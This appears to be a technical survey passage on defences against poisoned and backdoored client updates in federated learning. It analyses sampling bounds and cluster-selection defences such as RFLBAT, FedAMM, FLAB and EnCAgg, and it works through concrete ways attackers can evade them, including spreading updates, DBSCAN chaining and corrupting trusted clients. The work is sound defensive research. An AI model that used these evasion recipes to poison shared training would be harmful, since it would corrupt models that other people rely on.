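D measures how far the hostile share is from one half. It falls towards zero as β approaches one half, so the required sample grows without limit. The number of rounds has much less influence, because it appears inside a logarithm. For 500 rounds and p = 0.99, the formula gives these sizes:

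| Hostile share of the population | Sufficient sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |
| 45% | 2,431 |

If the population is smaller than the required sample, the server has to use every client. Allouah and colleagues also prove that the formula is nearly optimal. If the sample is smaller than the formula gives by more than a constant factor, some round will probably contain too many hostile clients, whatever aggregation method the server uses.

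They tested for such a threshold on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 150 clients, 30 of them hostile. Training over 500 rounds failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. This threshold is about half of the 57 in the table, so the formula is conservative, as expected of a guarantee. The server averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then took a trimmed mean instead of selecting a cluster, but it relied on the same honest majority.

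A robustness test can miss this problem if it has too few hostile clients to form a majority in any round. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on a population of 100 clients, 25 of them hostile, and varied the number sampled per round between 60 and 90. They found that FLAME blocked the backdoor in every round. Even if a sample of 60 had included all 25 hostile clients, they would have made up less than 42% of it.

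### Clients that are not always available

The calculation so far assumes that the server decides how many clients take part. But phones lose their connection and satellites move out of range, so the number can fall without warning. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) models each client as taking part in a round with probability p, independently of the others, and averages the hypergeometric formula over all the sample sizes that can result.

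Their example has 200 clients, 15% of them hostile, and a defence that tolerates less than 33% hostile updates in a round. With p = 0.02, four clients take part on average, and the hostile share reaches the limit in more than 21% of rounds. For a majority rule, where the limit is one half, the same formula gives a failure rate of about 10%, which is still high when 85% of clients are honest.

Lower participation doesn't always raise the risk. When p is so small that most rounds have a single participant, the chance of a hostile round approaches the hostile share, which is 15% in this example. The risk also depends on whether the number of participants is odd or even. One hostile client is enough for a tie when there are two participants, but it takes two to match or outnumber the honest clients when there are three.

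Maric and Abbas also simulated 300 rounds of training in which the hostile clients flipped the signs of their updates and the server took the median of each entry. With p = 0.30, the squared error of the model's weights fell below 0.001. With p = 0.03, it stayed around 0.01 and kept jumping. They caution that one round above the limit need not ruin a model, since the damage depends on the attack and on the honest updates. The simulation may understate the risk of selecting the largest cluster, because when hostile updates slightly outnumber honest ones, a median moves only part of the way toward them, while a server that selects the largest cluster may average only hostile updates.

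The simplest remedy is not to aggregate rounds with few participants. Maric and Abbas set a minimum of eight, which removed the jumps in the error but slowed training, because many rounds had fewer than eight participants at p = 0.03. Holding the updates until eight had arrived, instead of discarding them, restored most of the speed. In their population, a random group of eight still has about a 2% chance of being at least half hostile, so a majority rule would need a higher minimum for a long training run.

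A minimum size does not protect the server if hostile clients take part more often than benign ones. If hostile clients participate with probability p_B and benign clients with probability p_H, the hostile share among participants is approximately

$$\frac{f\,p_B}{f\,p_B+(N-f)\,p_H}$$

Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are hostile and always available, while each benign client is available a quarter of the time. An average round then has 20 hostile and 20 benign participants, even though four fifths of all clients are benign. Collecting more updates only brings the split closer to even. Maric and Abbas suggest limiting the weight of clients that take part unusually often, which requires the server to keep a record of each client across rounds. FLAME keeps no such record and processes each round separately.

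## Choosing by how tight or how anomalous a cluster is

A server can't choose between clusters by size when they are equally large, and it will choose the wrong one when most clients are hostile. Some defences therefore compare how similar the updates within each cluster are. They assume that hostile clients with a common goal send more similar updates than benign clients do, so they treat the tighter cluster as suspicious. Whether this assumption is true depends on the attack and on how much the benign clients' data vary.

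### Why a shared attack can make updates alike

Jebreel and colleagues trace the effect of label flipping to the network's output neurons, one for each class. For a training example, the error at output neuron i is p_i − y_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives to class i, and y_i is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Suppose hostile clients relabel sevens as ones. On a picture of a seven, an honest client's error is p_7 − 1 at neuron 7, which is negative, and p_1 at neuron 1, which is positive. A hostile client's error is p_7 at neuron 7 and p_1 − 1 at neuron 1, so both signs are reversed.

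To measure the effect, they had one client train twice on its CIFAR-10 images, first with the original labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs. The angle between the two full updates, each with about 11 million entries, was only 0.41°. For the weights of the cat and dog neurons alone, the angle was 115°, and the poisoned update was 2.8 times as long as the honest one.

The extra length may explain why hostile updates look tight. A partly trained model already fits the true labels fairly well, so honest clients make small corrections that depend heavily on each client's own data. False labels contradict the model, so the hostile clients all make large changes in one direction. Suppose each update is the sum of a part that its group shares and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two clients whose individual parts point in opposite directions are 60° apart if the shared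 part has length 1.73, but only 20° apart if it has length 5.67, although their data differ just as much.

By the same reasoning, the pattern can reverse. Once hostile clients have trained the model to classify sevens as ones, its predictions conflict with the true labels instead of the false ones. The honest clients then send large updates in a similar direction, and a rule that discards the tighter cluster would help to keep the model poisoned. Jebreel and colleagues saw denser hostile clusters in plots where 30% of the clients were hostile, so the model had probably not yet learned the false labels.

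### Weighing density against size

Their defence, from 2022, combines density with size. When clients hold similar or mildly different mixtures of classes, the server does the following in each round:

1. For each output neuron, it adds up the lengths of all the clients' gradients. It takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the likely original and false classes.
2. It keeps only the part of each update that belongs to those two neurons, and splits these parts into two clusters with k-means.
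3. For each update, it finds the largest angle to any other update in the same cluster, and averages these angles over the cluster.
4. It multiplies this average by the cluster's share of the clients, and discards the cluster with the lower score.

In symbols, with θ_ij for the angle between updates i and j, and n for the number of clients:

$$\text{score}(C)=\frac{|C|}{n}\cdot\Theta_C,\qquad \Theta_C=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\max_{j\in C}\theta_{ij}$$

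Suppose Θ is 60° for the benign cluster and 20° for the hostile one. With 12 benign and 8 hostile clients, the benign cluster scores 0.6 × 60 = 36 and the hostile cluster 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the server rightly discards the hostile cluster. With 4 benign and 16 hostile clients, the benign cluster scores 12 and the hostile cluster 16, so the server discards the benign cluster.

If n_b benign and n_h hostile clients form separate clusters, the server chooses correctly when

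$$\frac{n_h}{n_b}<\frac{\Theta_b}{\Theta_h}$$

With angles of 60° and 20°, the scores tie when there are three hostile clients for each benign one, or 15 to 5. A wider hostile spread lowers that limit:

| Hostile angle Θ_h, with Θ_b = 60° | Hostile clients per benign client at the tie | Hostile share at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 6 | 86% |
| 20° | 3 | 75% |
| 40° | 1.5 | 60% |
| 60° | 1 | 50% |
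| 90° | 0.67 | 40% |

In the last row, the server can select a hostile minority. Attackers may not need to spread out all their updates, because the score uses each update's largest angle. If seven of eight hostile updates lie close together and the eighth is 100° from all of them, Θ_h is 100°. If k-means keeps all eight in one cluster, that cluster scores 40 against 36 for the benign cluster, and the server discards all 12 benign updates.

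An extreme update could also form its own cluster. The cluster's score would be 0, because its only angle is the update's zero angle with itself. The server would discard that update and average the 12 benign updates with the remaining seven hostile ones. Clients that flip labels but otherwise follow the protocol would not produce such an update, but an attacker who edits updates directly could.

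Jebreel and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, with up to 50% of clients hostile. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, it removed every hostile client and kept every honest one, even at 50%. The two clusters were then equal in size, so the defence chose between them by density alone. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data with half the clients hostile, the standard deviation of accuracy on the attacked class during training was 17% of the mean with the defence and 38% without it. It was 14% for undefended training with no attack.

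Like other defences that always split the updates into two groups, this one discards benign updates when nobody attacks. This did little harm in the paper's tests, where accuracy on the same class was about as steady as with plain averaging.

The tests don't show whether the defence works against a hostile majority. Jebreel and colleagues assume that at most half of the clients holding examples of the original class are hostile, which can be a stricter limit than half of all clients. For example, if attackers relabel sevens and only ten of 20 clients have any, at most five of those ten may be hostile. Jebreel and colleagues also leave backdoor attacks to future work.

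### When each client holds a single class

Splitting the updates into two clusters makes little sense if each client has pictures of only one digit, because the benign updates then form a separate cluster for each digit. Jebreel and colleagues simulated this with 100 clients, of whom ten held sevens and ten held ones. Four of the clients with sevens relabelled their pictures as ones. Their updates formed a cluster close to the honest clients with ones, since both groups were training the model to predict "one".

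For this setting, the server uses HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of two. It averages the updates in each cluster and finds the output neuron with the longest gradient in each average. If two clusters have the same such neuron, the server discards the smaller cluster, in this case the four hostile clients rather than the ten honest ones. The preprint's pseudocode marks the larger cluster as bad, but its text marks the smaller one, and only the text's version fits the assumption behind the rule.

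The defence assumes that there are fewer hostile clients than honest clients holding the target class. Hostile clients may still outnumber the honest clients with the original class. For example, seven of the ten clients with sevens could be hostile. In the tests, the defence discarded no honest clients. But it relies on size, like the defences that keep the largest cluster, and does not use density in the final choice.

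The server also discards outliers, so a lone attacker can't escape by failing to form a cluster. This may also discard an honest client that is the only one with some class. The server can choose which variant to use by looking at the shape of the clusters or the signs of the gradients in the output layer. Jebreel and colleagues also suggest asking the clients which classes they hold, but hostile clients can lie.

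### RFLBAT: keeping the loosest cluster

*RFLBAT* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) applies the same premise to backdoors but ignores cluster size. The server reduces the updates to two dimensions with principal component analysis. Because extreme updates can distort k-means, it first removes any update whose total distance to the others is more than ten times the median total. It then forms several clusters with k-means and uses the full updates to compute each update's average cosine similarity to the rest of its cluster. It keeps the cluster with the lowest median of these averages. Finally, it removes outliers from that cluster with a stricter limit of four times the median.

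If benign updates are 60° apart and hostile ones 20° apart, their cosine similarities are 0.5 and 0.94. RFLBAT keeps the benign cluster whether it has 12 members or 4, so it works with 4 benign and 16 hostile clients, where Jebreel and colleagues' score fails.

However, a rule that ignores cluster size can select a small hostile group. Two hostile updates at a right angle have a similarity of 0. If k-means puts them in a cluster of their own, RFLBAT selects them over 18 benign updates.

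A larger hostile group can also spread out without weakening its attack. Suppose eight hostile clients start with the same poisoned update. Each adds a vector as long as that update and at right angles to it, chosen so that the eight additions sum to zero. Any two of the resulting updates are about 65° apart, with a similarity of 0.43, which is lower than the benign 0.5. If the eight still share a cluster, RFLBAT keeps it, and their average is the original poisoned update. The size-and-density score would still discard them here, by 26 to 36.

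Wang and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind. Their hostile clients used the same training settings as the benign ones and differed only in their data. The attack success rate on non-IID MNIST was 1.1%, 0.7% and 0.6% when 10%, 50% and 90% of the 100 clients were hostile. On FEMNIST it stayed below 1.5%. The highest rate was 11.8%, on non-IID Amazon food reviews with 90% of clients hostile. In that test, the backdoor succeeded every time against four other methods, including MultiKrum and the geometric median.

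The attack's success rate sometimes fell as the share of hostile clients rose. On IID food reviews, it was 4.6% with 10% of clients hostile and 1.5% with 90%. Wang and colleagues suspect that more poisoned updates entered the selected cluster when fewer clients were hostile.

In another test of RFLBAT, 40 hostile clients were divided into four groups, each planting a different part of the trigger. The benign MNIST updates were too scattered to form one cluster, so RFLBAT kept only some of them, and clean accuracy was 89.1%. When the attackers multiplied their updates by 100, the benign and hostile updates separated clearly and clean accuracy rose to 90.2%. RFLBAT was weakest on the most uneven MNIST split, where the benign updates broke into many small clusters and the server could keep only one.

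### When benign updates are the tighter ones

Honest clients can send very similar updates if their data are simple and IID. FoolsGold, a defence from 2020, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. When Jebreel and colleagues tested it on IID MNIST, label flipping succeeded almost every time because FoolsGold penalised the honest clients for their similar updates. It did well on IID CIFAR-10, whose images vary more, but much worse on non-IID CIFAR-10.

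FEDCPA, an earlier defence, makes the opposite assumption, that benign models are the similar ones. It compares which weights matter most and least in each client's model. Benign models tend to agree on these weights even when their data differ, while malicious models do not. *FedAMM* accepts this finding when malicious clients are a minority, but reports that when they are the majority, their models agree with one another more than benign ones do.

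They compared the two defences when hostile clients added random noise to their updates. The table gives clean accuracy:

| Hostile share | MNIST, FEDCPA | MNIST, FedAMM | CIFAR-10, FEDCPA | CIFAR-10, FedAMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 78.0% | 81.6% |
| 40% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 77.2% | 75.4% |
| 60% | 88.0% | 98.4% | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| 80% | 66.9% | 98.3% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

FEDCPA did better than FedAMM in three of the four comparisons where a minority of clients were hostile, and FedAMM did better in all four where a majority were. Gai and colleagues say FEDCPA has the advantage because random noise has no common direction, so a small number of hostile models have little in common. But independent noise has no common direction however many clients send it, so similarity alone can't easily explain why FedAMM did well when 60% and 80% of clients were hostile. FedAMM's way of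 scoring clusters may be part of the explanation.

### FedAMM: scoring the important weights

FedAMM reduces the clients' models to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis. It then clusters them by cosine distance with OPTICS, a density method that, like HDBSCAN, needs no fixed radius. In an example where 60% of clients were hostile, HDBSCAN split the benign models into several clusters, while OPTICS kept most of them in one.

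To choose a cluster, the server rates each weight's importance as the absolute value of the weight times its latest change. It lists the most and least important weights of each model. For every pair of models, it measures how much these lists overlap and how similarly the two models rank the shared weights. A model's score combines its average agreement with the other clients' models and its agreement with the global model. The server adds up the scores in each cluster and keeps the cluster with the lowest total. Like FLAME, it then shortens long updates and adds noise, but it adds the noise only to layers that are changing little.

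Because the server adds the scores instead of averaging them, small clusters have an advantage. Suppose each benign model scores 0.4 and each hostile model 0.5. With 4 benign and 16 hostile models, the totals are 1.6 and 8, and the server correctly keeps the benign cluster. With 12 benign and 8 hostile models, they are 4.8 and 4, and it keeps the hostile one. If all scores are positive and each side forms a single cluster, a correct choice requires

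$$\frac{s_h}{s_b}>\frac{n_b}{n_h}$$

where s_b and s_h are the average scores of benign and hostile models. This is easy to satisfy when hostile clients are the majority. When only 20% are hostile, a hostile model has to score more than four times as high as a benign one, even though the score compares it mostly with benign models.

FedAMM's reported results are nevertheless good whether few or most clients are hostile. Gai and colleagues used 100 clients and sampled 40 per round. The hostile clients planted a backdoor triggered by a small patch of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 4.8% with 20% of clients hostile, 7.2% with 50% and 5.1% with 90%. On MNIST, it was 0.14%, 0.14% and 3.0%. The results at 20% are hard to explain from the published formula. The benign models may have split into several clusters with small totals, the code may divide by cluster size, or the later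 clipping and noise may have blocked the backdoor.

In a separate test that varied how non-IID the data was, at least 99% of the models FedAMM kept on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were benign. On Fashion-MNIST, this share fell as low as 92.8%, a contamination of about 0.07. On CIFAR-10, 80% to 84% of the models it discarded were hostile and the rest were benign.

FedAMM's claim to withstand a hostile majority depends on the same weights being important across the hostile models. Gai and colleagues also assume that the attackers don't know how the defence works. Attackers who did know could try to make the important weights differ between their models while keeping the same backdoor.

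### FLAB: finding the attackers' target label

*FLAB* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses signs that a client trained on too many examples with one label, rather than tightness. The signs are in the output layer's biases, the constants that the network adds to each output neuron. For one batch of training data, the gradient of a neuron's bias is roughly the average probability that the model gives to the neuron's class minus that class's share of the labels. An over-represented label therefore makes the gradient for its neuron's bias unusually negative.

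Suppose there are ten classes and an untrained model gives each a probability of 0.1. A hostile client relabels 40% of its batch as threes, and the other 60% is spread evenly over all ten classes. Threes then make up 46% of the labels and every other class makes up 6%. The entry for three is 0.1 − 0.46 = −0.36, and every other entry is 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04. The gap of 0.40 equals the poisoned share of the batch.

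The server uses this gap in four steps:

1. For each update, it records the label with the most negative entry and the gap between that entry and the median of the others.
2. It splits the gaps into two clusters with k-means and treats the clients in the cluster with larger gaps as suspects.
3. It counts the suspects' labels and takes the most common one as the attackers' target. If there is a tie, it drops the suspect with the smallest gap and counts again.
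4. It discards every update in the round with that label, including those outside the suspect cluster, and averages the rest.

More hostile clients make the target label easier to find, as long as they all use the same one. With 16 hostile clients relabelling pictures as threes and 4 benign clients with balanced data, "three" easily gets the highest count. FLAB's claim of success against a hostile majority depends on assuming this shared target. Unlike EnCAgg, which compares clusters with something the server already trusts, FLAB and FedAMM use only the updates. They avoid the two-worlds argument by assuming limits on what hostile clients can send.

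Wang and colleagues tested FLAB with 20 clients per round, including every hostile client each time. On MNIST, the attackers divided a backdoor's trigger among themselves. Their average success rate stayed below 0.7% with 5% to 90% of clients hostile, but MNIST was not a demanding test, since a rival method, MoNNA (2023), kept the rate below 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor responded to images with an unusual style. Its success rate under FLAB stayed between 2.0% and 4.2% with 5% to 80% of clients hostile, while under MoNNA it reached 57% at 80%. With 80% of clients hostile, however, FLAB's best clean accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 68.1% for undefended training, because few benign updates remained.

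Attackers can hide the label by poisoning less data. On MNIST, FLAB found the right label in every round when hostile clients poisoned 30% of their examples, but in only 39% of rounds when they poisoned 6%. The attack's average success rate rose from 0.24% to 6.2%. When they poisoned 1%, FLAB found the label in just 23% of rounds, but the attack was too weak to plant the backdoor.

FLAB also removes some updates when nobody attacks. Its clean accuracy was lower than plain averaging's by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST. Wang and colleagues argue that removing clients with unbalanced data does little harm and can reduce overfitting. Their argument would be weaker if those clients held nearly all the images of some digit.

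FLAB fails against attacks that leave the overall mix of labels largely unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested two such attacks. In the first, hostile clients poisoned only images of threes that were already labelled "three". In the second, they poisoned only images of sevens and relabelled them as threes. FLAB did not effectively reduce the attack success rate in either case. The second attack closely resembles the label flipping that Jebreel and colleagues set out to stop.

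Using two target labels would also weaken FLAB, because the server removes the updates for only one label per round.

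## Choosing the cluster nearest to something trusted

FLAB and FedAMM look for signs of an attack in the updates, and an attacker can try to hide those signs. The server can instead compare the clusters with a trusted reference and keep the cluster nearest to it. The choice then depends less on the clusters' size and tightness and more on the quality of the reference.

### The previous global model

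Every server could use the global model it sent out at the start of the round as its trusted reference. *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) does this in RKD, a defence against backdoors. The server computes one number per client, the cosine similarity between the client's complete model and the global model. It runs HDBSCAN on these numbers and keeps the cluster with the highest average similarity.

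*FedGrad* (2023) gives a reason to expect this to work: benign clients' models come closer to the global model once it has almost converged. Earlier in training, however, the benign clients that have learned the most have also moved furthest from the global model. A client that returns the global model unchanged has a similarity of 1 to it, the highest possible. If eight of 20 clients do this, they form the closest cluster, the server selects it, and the model stops learning.

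A small poisoned update can also score higher than a large honest one. Suppose the global model is (10, 0), 12 honest clients send the update (0, 1) and eight hostile clients send (0, −0.3). The honest models have a similarity of 0.995 to the global model and the poisoned ones 0.9996, so the server selects the poisoned cluster. The next round starts from (10, −0.3). The honest clients now need a larger update, so their models are even less similar to the reference. The previous model is a weak reference because it is built from updates the server accepted earlier, so one bad choice makes the next more likely.

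Some attackers already train for closeness. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes a backdoor attack that minimises

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\Delta}$$

where the first term is the model's error on the backdoor and the second grows with the distance from the original weights. The attacker uses the smallest α that still plants the backdoor.

Forcing updates to stay close does restrict an attacker. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that capping the length of updates considerably limited the backdoors known at the time. But a cap treats all updates below it alike, while RKD's rule favors the closest. Caps also reduced accuracy in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), and lower caps reduced it more.

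Alharbi and colleagues tested RKD with 30 clients, of whom 20%, 40% or 60% were hostile, against five backdoor attacks, one of which scales its updates down to look harmless. They report clean accuracy above 80% and attack success rates below 17%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because RKD then keeps only the models near the median of the selected cluster and uses them to train a new model on unlabelled server data. Without the median step, the attack success rate rose when 60% of clients were hostile.

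The minimum cluster size also affected the result. When Alharbi and colleagues fixed it at two, poisoned updates dominated the small clusters, so they set it to max(2, ⌈0.2N − t⌉) for N clients in round t, counting from zero. With 30 clients, this gives 6, 5, 4 and 3 in the first four rounds and 2 in every later one. If the code follows the formula, the whole benefit comes from those four rounds. Four rounds could be enough because RKD's main version withholds the new global model from clients it has flagged. Those clients keep training their old models and may drift away from the reference. A benign client flagged by mistake may drift away too.

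### A few known benign clients

*FedGrad* treats the client closest to its nearest neighbours as benign. It splits the clients into two groups with k-means and keeps the group that contains this client. The number of neighbours depends on an estimate of how many clients are hostile, and the method relies on benign clients outnumbering hostile ones.

EnCAgg, from May 2026, needs no such guess, because the server knows from the start that k of the clients are benign. Zhang and colleagues require k to be at least two and at most half the number of benign clients. A company might, for example, enrol some devices that it runs itself. Each round begins as follows:

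1. The server projects all the updates onto their first two principal components. If poisoned updates differ strongly from benign ones in some direction, that direction should influence the projection.
2. It measures the distance between every pair of known clients in this plane and takes a low quantile of these distances as the radius ε. The two clients that are this far apart become the root clients.
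3. It runs DBSCAN with radius ε and a minimum of five points.
4. It selects one cluster with the help of the root clients.
5. It removes from that cluster every update that lies further than γε from all the known clients. It keeps the outliers for a second clustering.

With k known clients there are k(k − 1)/2 distances. If the server sorts them from smallest to largest, the radius is

$$\varepsilon=d_{(\lceil r\,k(k-1)/2\rceil)}$$

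In the experiments, r is 0.2 and γ is 3. Four known clients have six pairwise distances, and ε is the second smallest. Because the radius comes from the current round's updates, it shrinks when benign updates become shorter late in training. A low quantile also keeps one unusual known client from making the radius too large.

In step 4, the server first checks whether the two root clients belong to a cluster. If they do, it selects that cluster. If they are outliers and there are at least two clusters, it selects the one whose centre has the smallest average distance to the root clients. If there are fewer than two clusters, it makes no decision yet.

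The second rule always selects something, even if every cluster is hostile, but the limit γε then removes the members of a distant hostile cluster. In the third case, according to the description, the server labels all the updates as outliers and screens them further. In the pseudocode, it screens only the existing outliers and discards a lone cluster. This removes a hostile cluster, but it also removes a benign one if the root clients lie at its edge.

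This third case may be common in a heavy attack. Suppose 12 of 20 clients send poisoned updates. If the distances between the known clients are typical, about a fifth of all pairs of benign updates lie within ε of each other. Each of the eight benign updates has on average 1.4 benign neighbours, but it needs four to be a core point. Updates near the centre have more neighbours, but the benign group may still be too sparse to form a cluster. The 12 poisoned updates form one easily if they are similar.

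### Recovering benign outliers

The outliers can include honest clients with unusual data. To recover them, the server adds artificial points at the edge of the benign cluster. DBSCAN then joins an outlier to the cluster if an artificial point lies within ε of both and has enough neighbours to be a core point.

A small neural network generates these points from random numbers. After each round, the server trains the network with a three-part loss. One part compares the network's prediction of which points would join the benign cluster with which points did. Another penalises points that are spread unevenly around the cluster's centre, and the third penalises points that are closer to one another than a minimum distance.

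Before the second clustering, the server computes new principal components from the remaining updates. It then runs DBSCAN on these updates and the generated points, selects a cluster as before, and takes the plain average of the real updates in it. It discards all other updates, including those that are still outliers. If the root clients are again outliers and there is only one cluster, the server averages only the known clients' updates.

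Zhang and colleagues keep the same ε for the second clustering although the plane has changed. If one of the first plane's two components captured the gap between benign and poisoned updates, the benign updates could spread only along the other. With most poisoned updates gone, the benign updates may spread along both components, which increases the distances between them. With the same ε, the second clustering is then stricter than the first and depends more on the generated points.

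Those points can also connect a poisoned outlier to the benign cluster. The method assumes that benign updates are more similar to one another than to poisoned ones. Attackers who imitate benign updates try to make that assumption false.

### Tests with 10% and 60% hostile clients

Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. They also trained a news recommender with 50 clients on MIND, a Microsoft dataset of 65,238 articles and 50,000 users. They used three untargeted attacks. LIE, from *A Little Is Enough*, shifts benign updates slightly in the wrong direction. Min-Max does as much damage as it can while staying within a set distance of benign updates. UA-FedRec targets news recommenders, and they adapted part of it for images.

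The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two of the compared methods, DPFLA and FLGuardian, use clustering and fail when most clients are hostile. FLTrust uses a clean dataset on the server as its own reference.

| Defence | No attack | LIE, 10% hostile | Min-Max, 10% | UA-FedRec, 60% | LIE, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 11.2% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
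| DPFLA | 81.5% | 39.5% | 41.4% | 2.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 79.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

With 10% hostile clients, EnCAgg is only slightly better than FLGuardian, and FLGuardian is more accurate on MNIST under the Min-Max attack (98.22% to 98.16%). With 60% hostile clients, EnCAgg is the only method that withstands all three attacks, and its MNIST accuracy stays at 97.8% or more.

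On MIND, the main measure is AUC, the probability that the model ranks an article the user clicked above one the user ignored, so 50% is no better than guessing. With 60% hostile clients, EnCAgg scored between 62.9% and 64.0%, while FLTrust, the next best method, stayed below 54%. Under the UA-FedRec attack, EnCAgg's AUC fell only from 65.3% to 62.3% as the hostile share rose from 5% to 80%.

These shares are upper limits, because the hostile clients send honest updates in some rounds. Zhang and colleagues don't say how often. If each of 12 hostile clients independently poisoned its update half the time, at least ten of the 20 updates would be poisoned in only 2% of rounds. The tests may therefore contain far fewer rounds with a hostile majority than a reader would expect from the 60% figure.

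Zhang and colleagues also omit an obvious comparison with a server that averages only the updates from its k known benign clients, which is safe however many other clients are hostile. EnCAgg is worth its complexity only if the additional benign updates improve the model more than the occasional poisoned update harms it. With 12 of 20 clients hostile, k can be as high as four, half of all benign clients. They report neither the k they used nor how often the server fell back on the known clients, so some of the accuracy with 60% of clients hostile may come from the fallback rather than the clustering.

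In the ablations, the generated points and the projection give modest gains. On MIND, with 10% of clients hostile, performance fell by about 0.1 points without the generated points, 0.7 without the projection and 1.3 without either. The ablations don't cover 60% hostile clients, where the choice of cluster matters most. In a separate test on the image datasets, accuracy was stable for r between 0.1 and 0.3. Larger values let in poisoned updates, especially when 60% of clients were hostile.

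### Unrepresentative or hostile known clients

The known clients set EnCAgg's radius ε, guide the selection and mark the region in which updates may lie. If they all hold similar data, their updates lie close together, so ε is small and the server rejects benign clients with other kinds of data. If the known clients differ from one another more than most clients do, ε is large and the server accepts poisoned updates more easily.

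Suppose five benign clients are the only ones with pictures of some digit, and none of them is a known client. If their updates lie within ε of one another, they form a separate cluster, which the server discards in the first clustering. If there were only four such clients, away from the other updates, they would be outliers, and the second clustering could still recover them. The server can discard the five clients' updates in every round, because the known clients stay the same.

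Zhang and colleagues don't test different choices of known clients or say how they divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among the clients. The closest evidence is about clean data held by the server. *FoggyTrust* (2026) argues that FLTrust may distrust harmless updates because the clients' data differ from the server's. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), with 60% hostile clients, a defence's best accuracy fell from 84.0% to 76.1% when the trusted images were strongly distorted, but only to 83.1% when they were grayscale. A moderately unrepresentative reference may therefore be tolerable, although the clients in that test had IID data.

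A hostile client among the known ones is more dangerous, and the danger depends on k. With k = 2, there is only one distance, so one hostile client can control the radius ε. If it sends an update far from all the others, ε becomes so large that every update passes. With k = 4, one distant hostile client has little effect on ε, because its three distances are the largest of the six and ε is the second smallest.

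Two hostile clients among four can control which cluster the server selects. Suppose they send updates near the other poisoned ones, far from the benign group. The two smallest distances are then those within the hostile pair and within the benign pair. If the hostile pair is slightly further apart than the benign pair, its distance is the second smallest, and the two hostile clients become the root clients. The server then selects their cluster. The limit γε does not help, because it also counts distances from these two clients.

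The fallback averages the known clients' updates without any check, so with k = 4 a single hostile client can determine the result by sending an update with a very large norm.

### Chaining

DBSCAN can join distant points through a dense chain of points between them, and this weakness was known before the algorithm was used in federated learning. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) attacked a tool that finds plagiarised Android apps by clustering them. They merged unrelated clusters by adding apps that bridged the gap, and a few merges made the tool much less accurate. Different settings meant the attacker had to add more apps, but they also made the tool miss plagiarism.

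In EnCAgg, hostile clients can build such a chain outwards from the benign cluster. Suppose ε = 1 and the benign updates lie around 0 on a line. If DBSCAN requires a minimum of five points, the chain must be fairly dense, but eight poisoned updates are enough, placed at intervals of 0.5 from 0.5 to 4. Each update up to 3 is a core point because it has two neighbours on either side within the radius, and the last two join as neighbours of core points. DBSCAN therefore puts all eight in the same cluster as the benign updates.

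The limit γε keeps a chain of updates from reaching arbitrarily far. With γ = 3 and a known client at 0, the server removes the updates at 3.5 and 4 but keeps the other six. This limit is three times the clustering radius, although Zhang and colleagues call it a tighter radius. Poisoned updates near the benign ones can still get through. An update has to be close to only one known client, so a known client far from the others extends the permitted region.

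Added points can also split clusters. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018) attacked methods that choose their own number of clusters. When the attacker controlled 20% of the data, the number of clusters rose from 4 to between about 7 and 14. Added points can't split a DBSCAN cluster if the radius is fixed, because they never remove a neighbour from another point. In EnCAgg, however, extra updates also change the projection, which changes every distance.

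### What the projection can hide

The server measures closeness in two dimensions but averages the full updates. Two updates can coincide in the plane and differ greatly elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues bound this hidden difference in a lemma. If a poisoned update g_m lies within γε of a benign update g_a in the plane, their distance in the full space satisfies

$$\lVert g_m-g_a\rVert^2\le\gamma^2\varepsilon^2+2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2$$

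where n is the number of updates, d the number of weights and λ₂ the variance along the second principal component. The first term covers the plane and the second covers the other d − 2 directions. For 20 clients and a network with 11 million weights, the second term is about 418 million times λ₂. It allows a hidden distance of about 20,000 times √λ₂, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing for a large model.

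The lemma is looser than it needs to be. Its proof allows the same two updates to lie at opposite extremes in every remaining direction, which is impossible because principal components are uncorrelated. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the updates minus their mean. The difference g_m − g_a equals Xᵀz, where z has one entry of +1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, so its squared length is 2. Outside the first two components, multiplying by Xᵀ can increase a squared length by a factor of at most (n − 1)λ₃, where λ₃ is the variance along the third. This gives

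$$\lVert g_m-g_a\rVert^2\le\gamma^2\varepsilon^2+2(n-1)\lambda_3$$

The size of the model no longer appears in the bound. For 20 clients, the second term is 38λ₃, so the hidden distance is at most about 6.2√λ₃.

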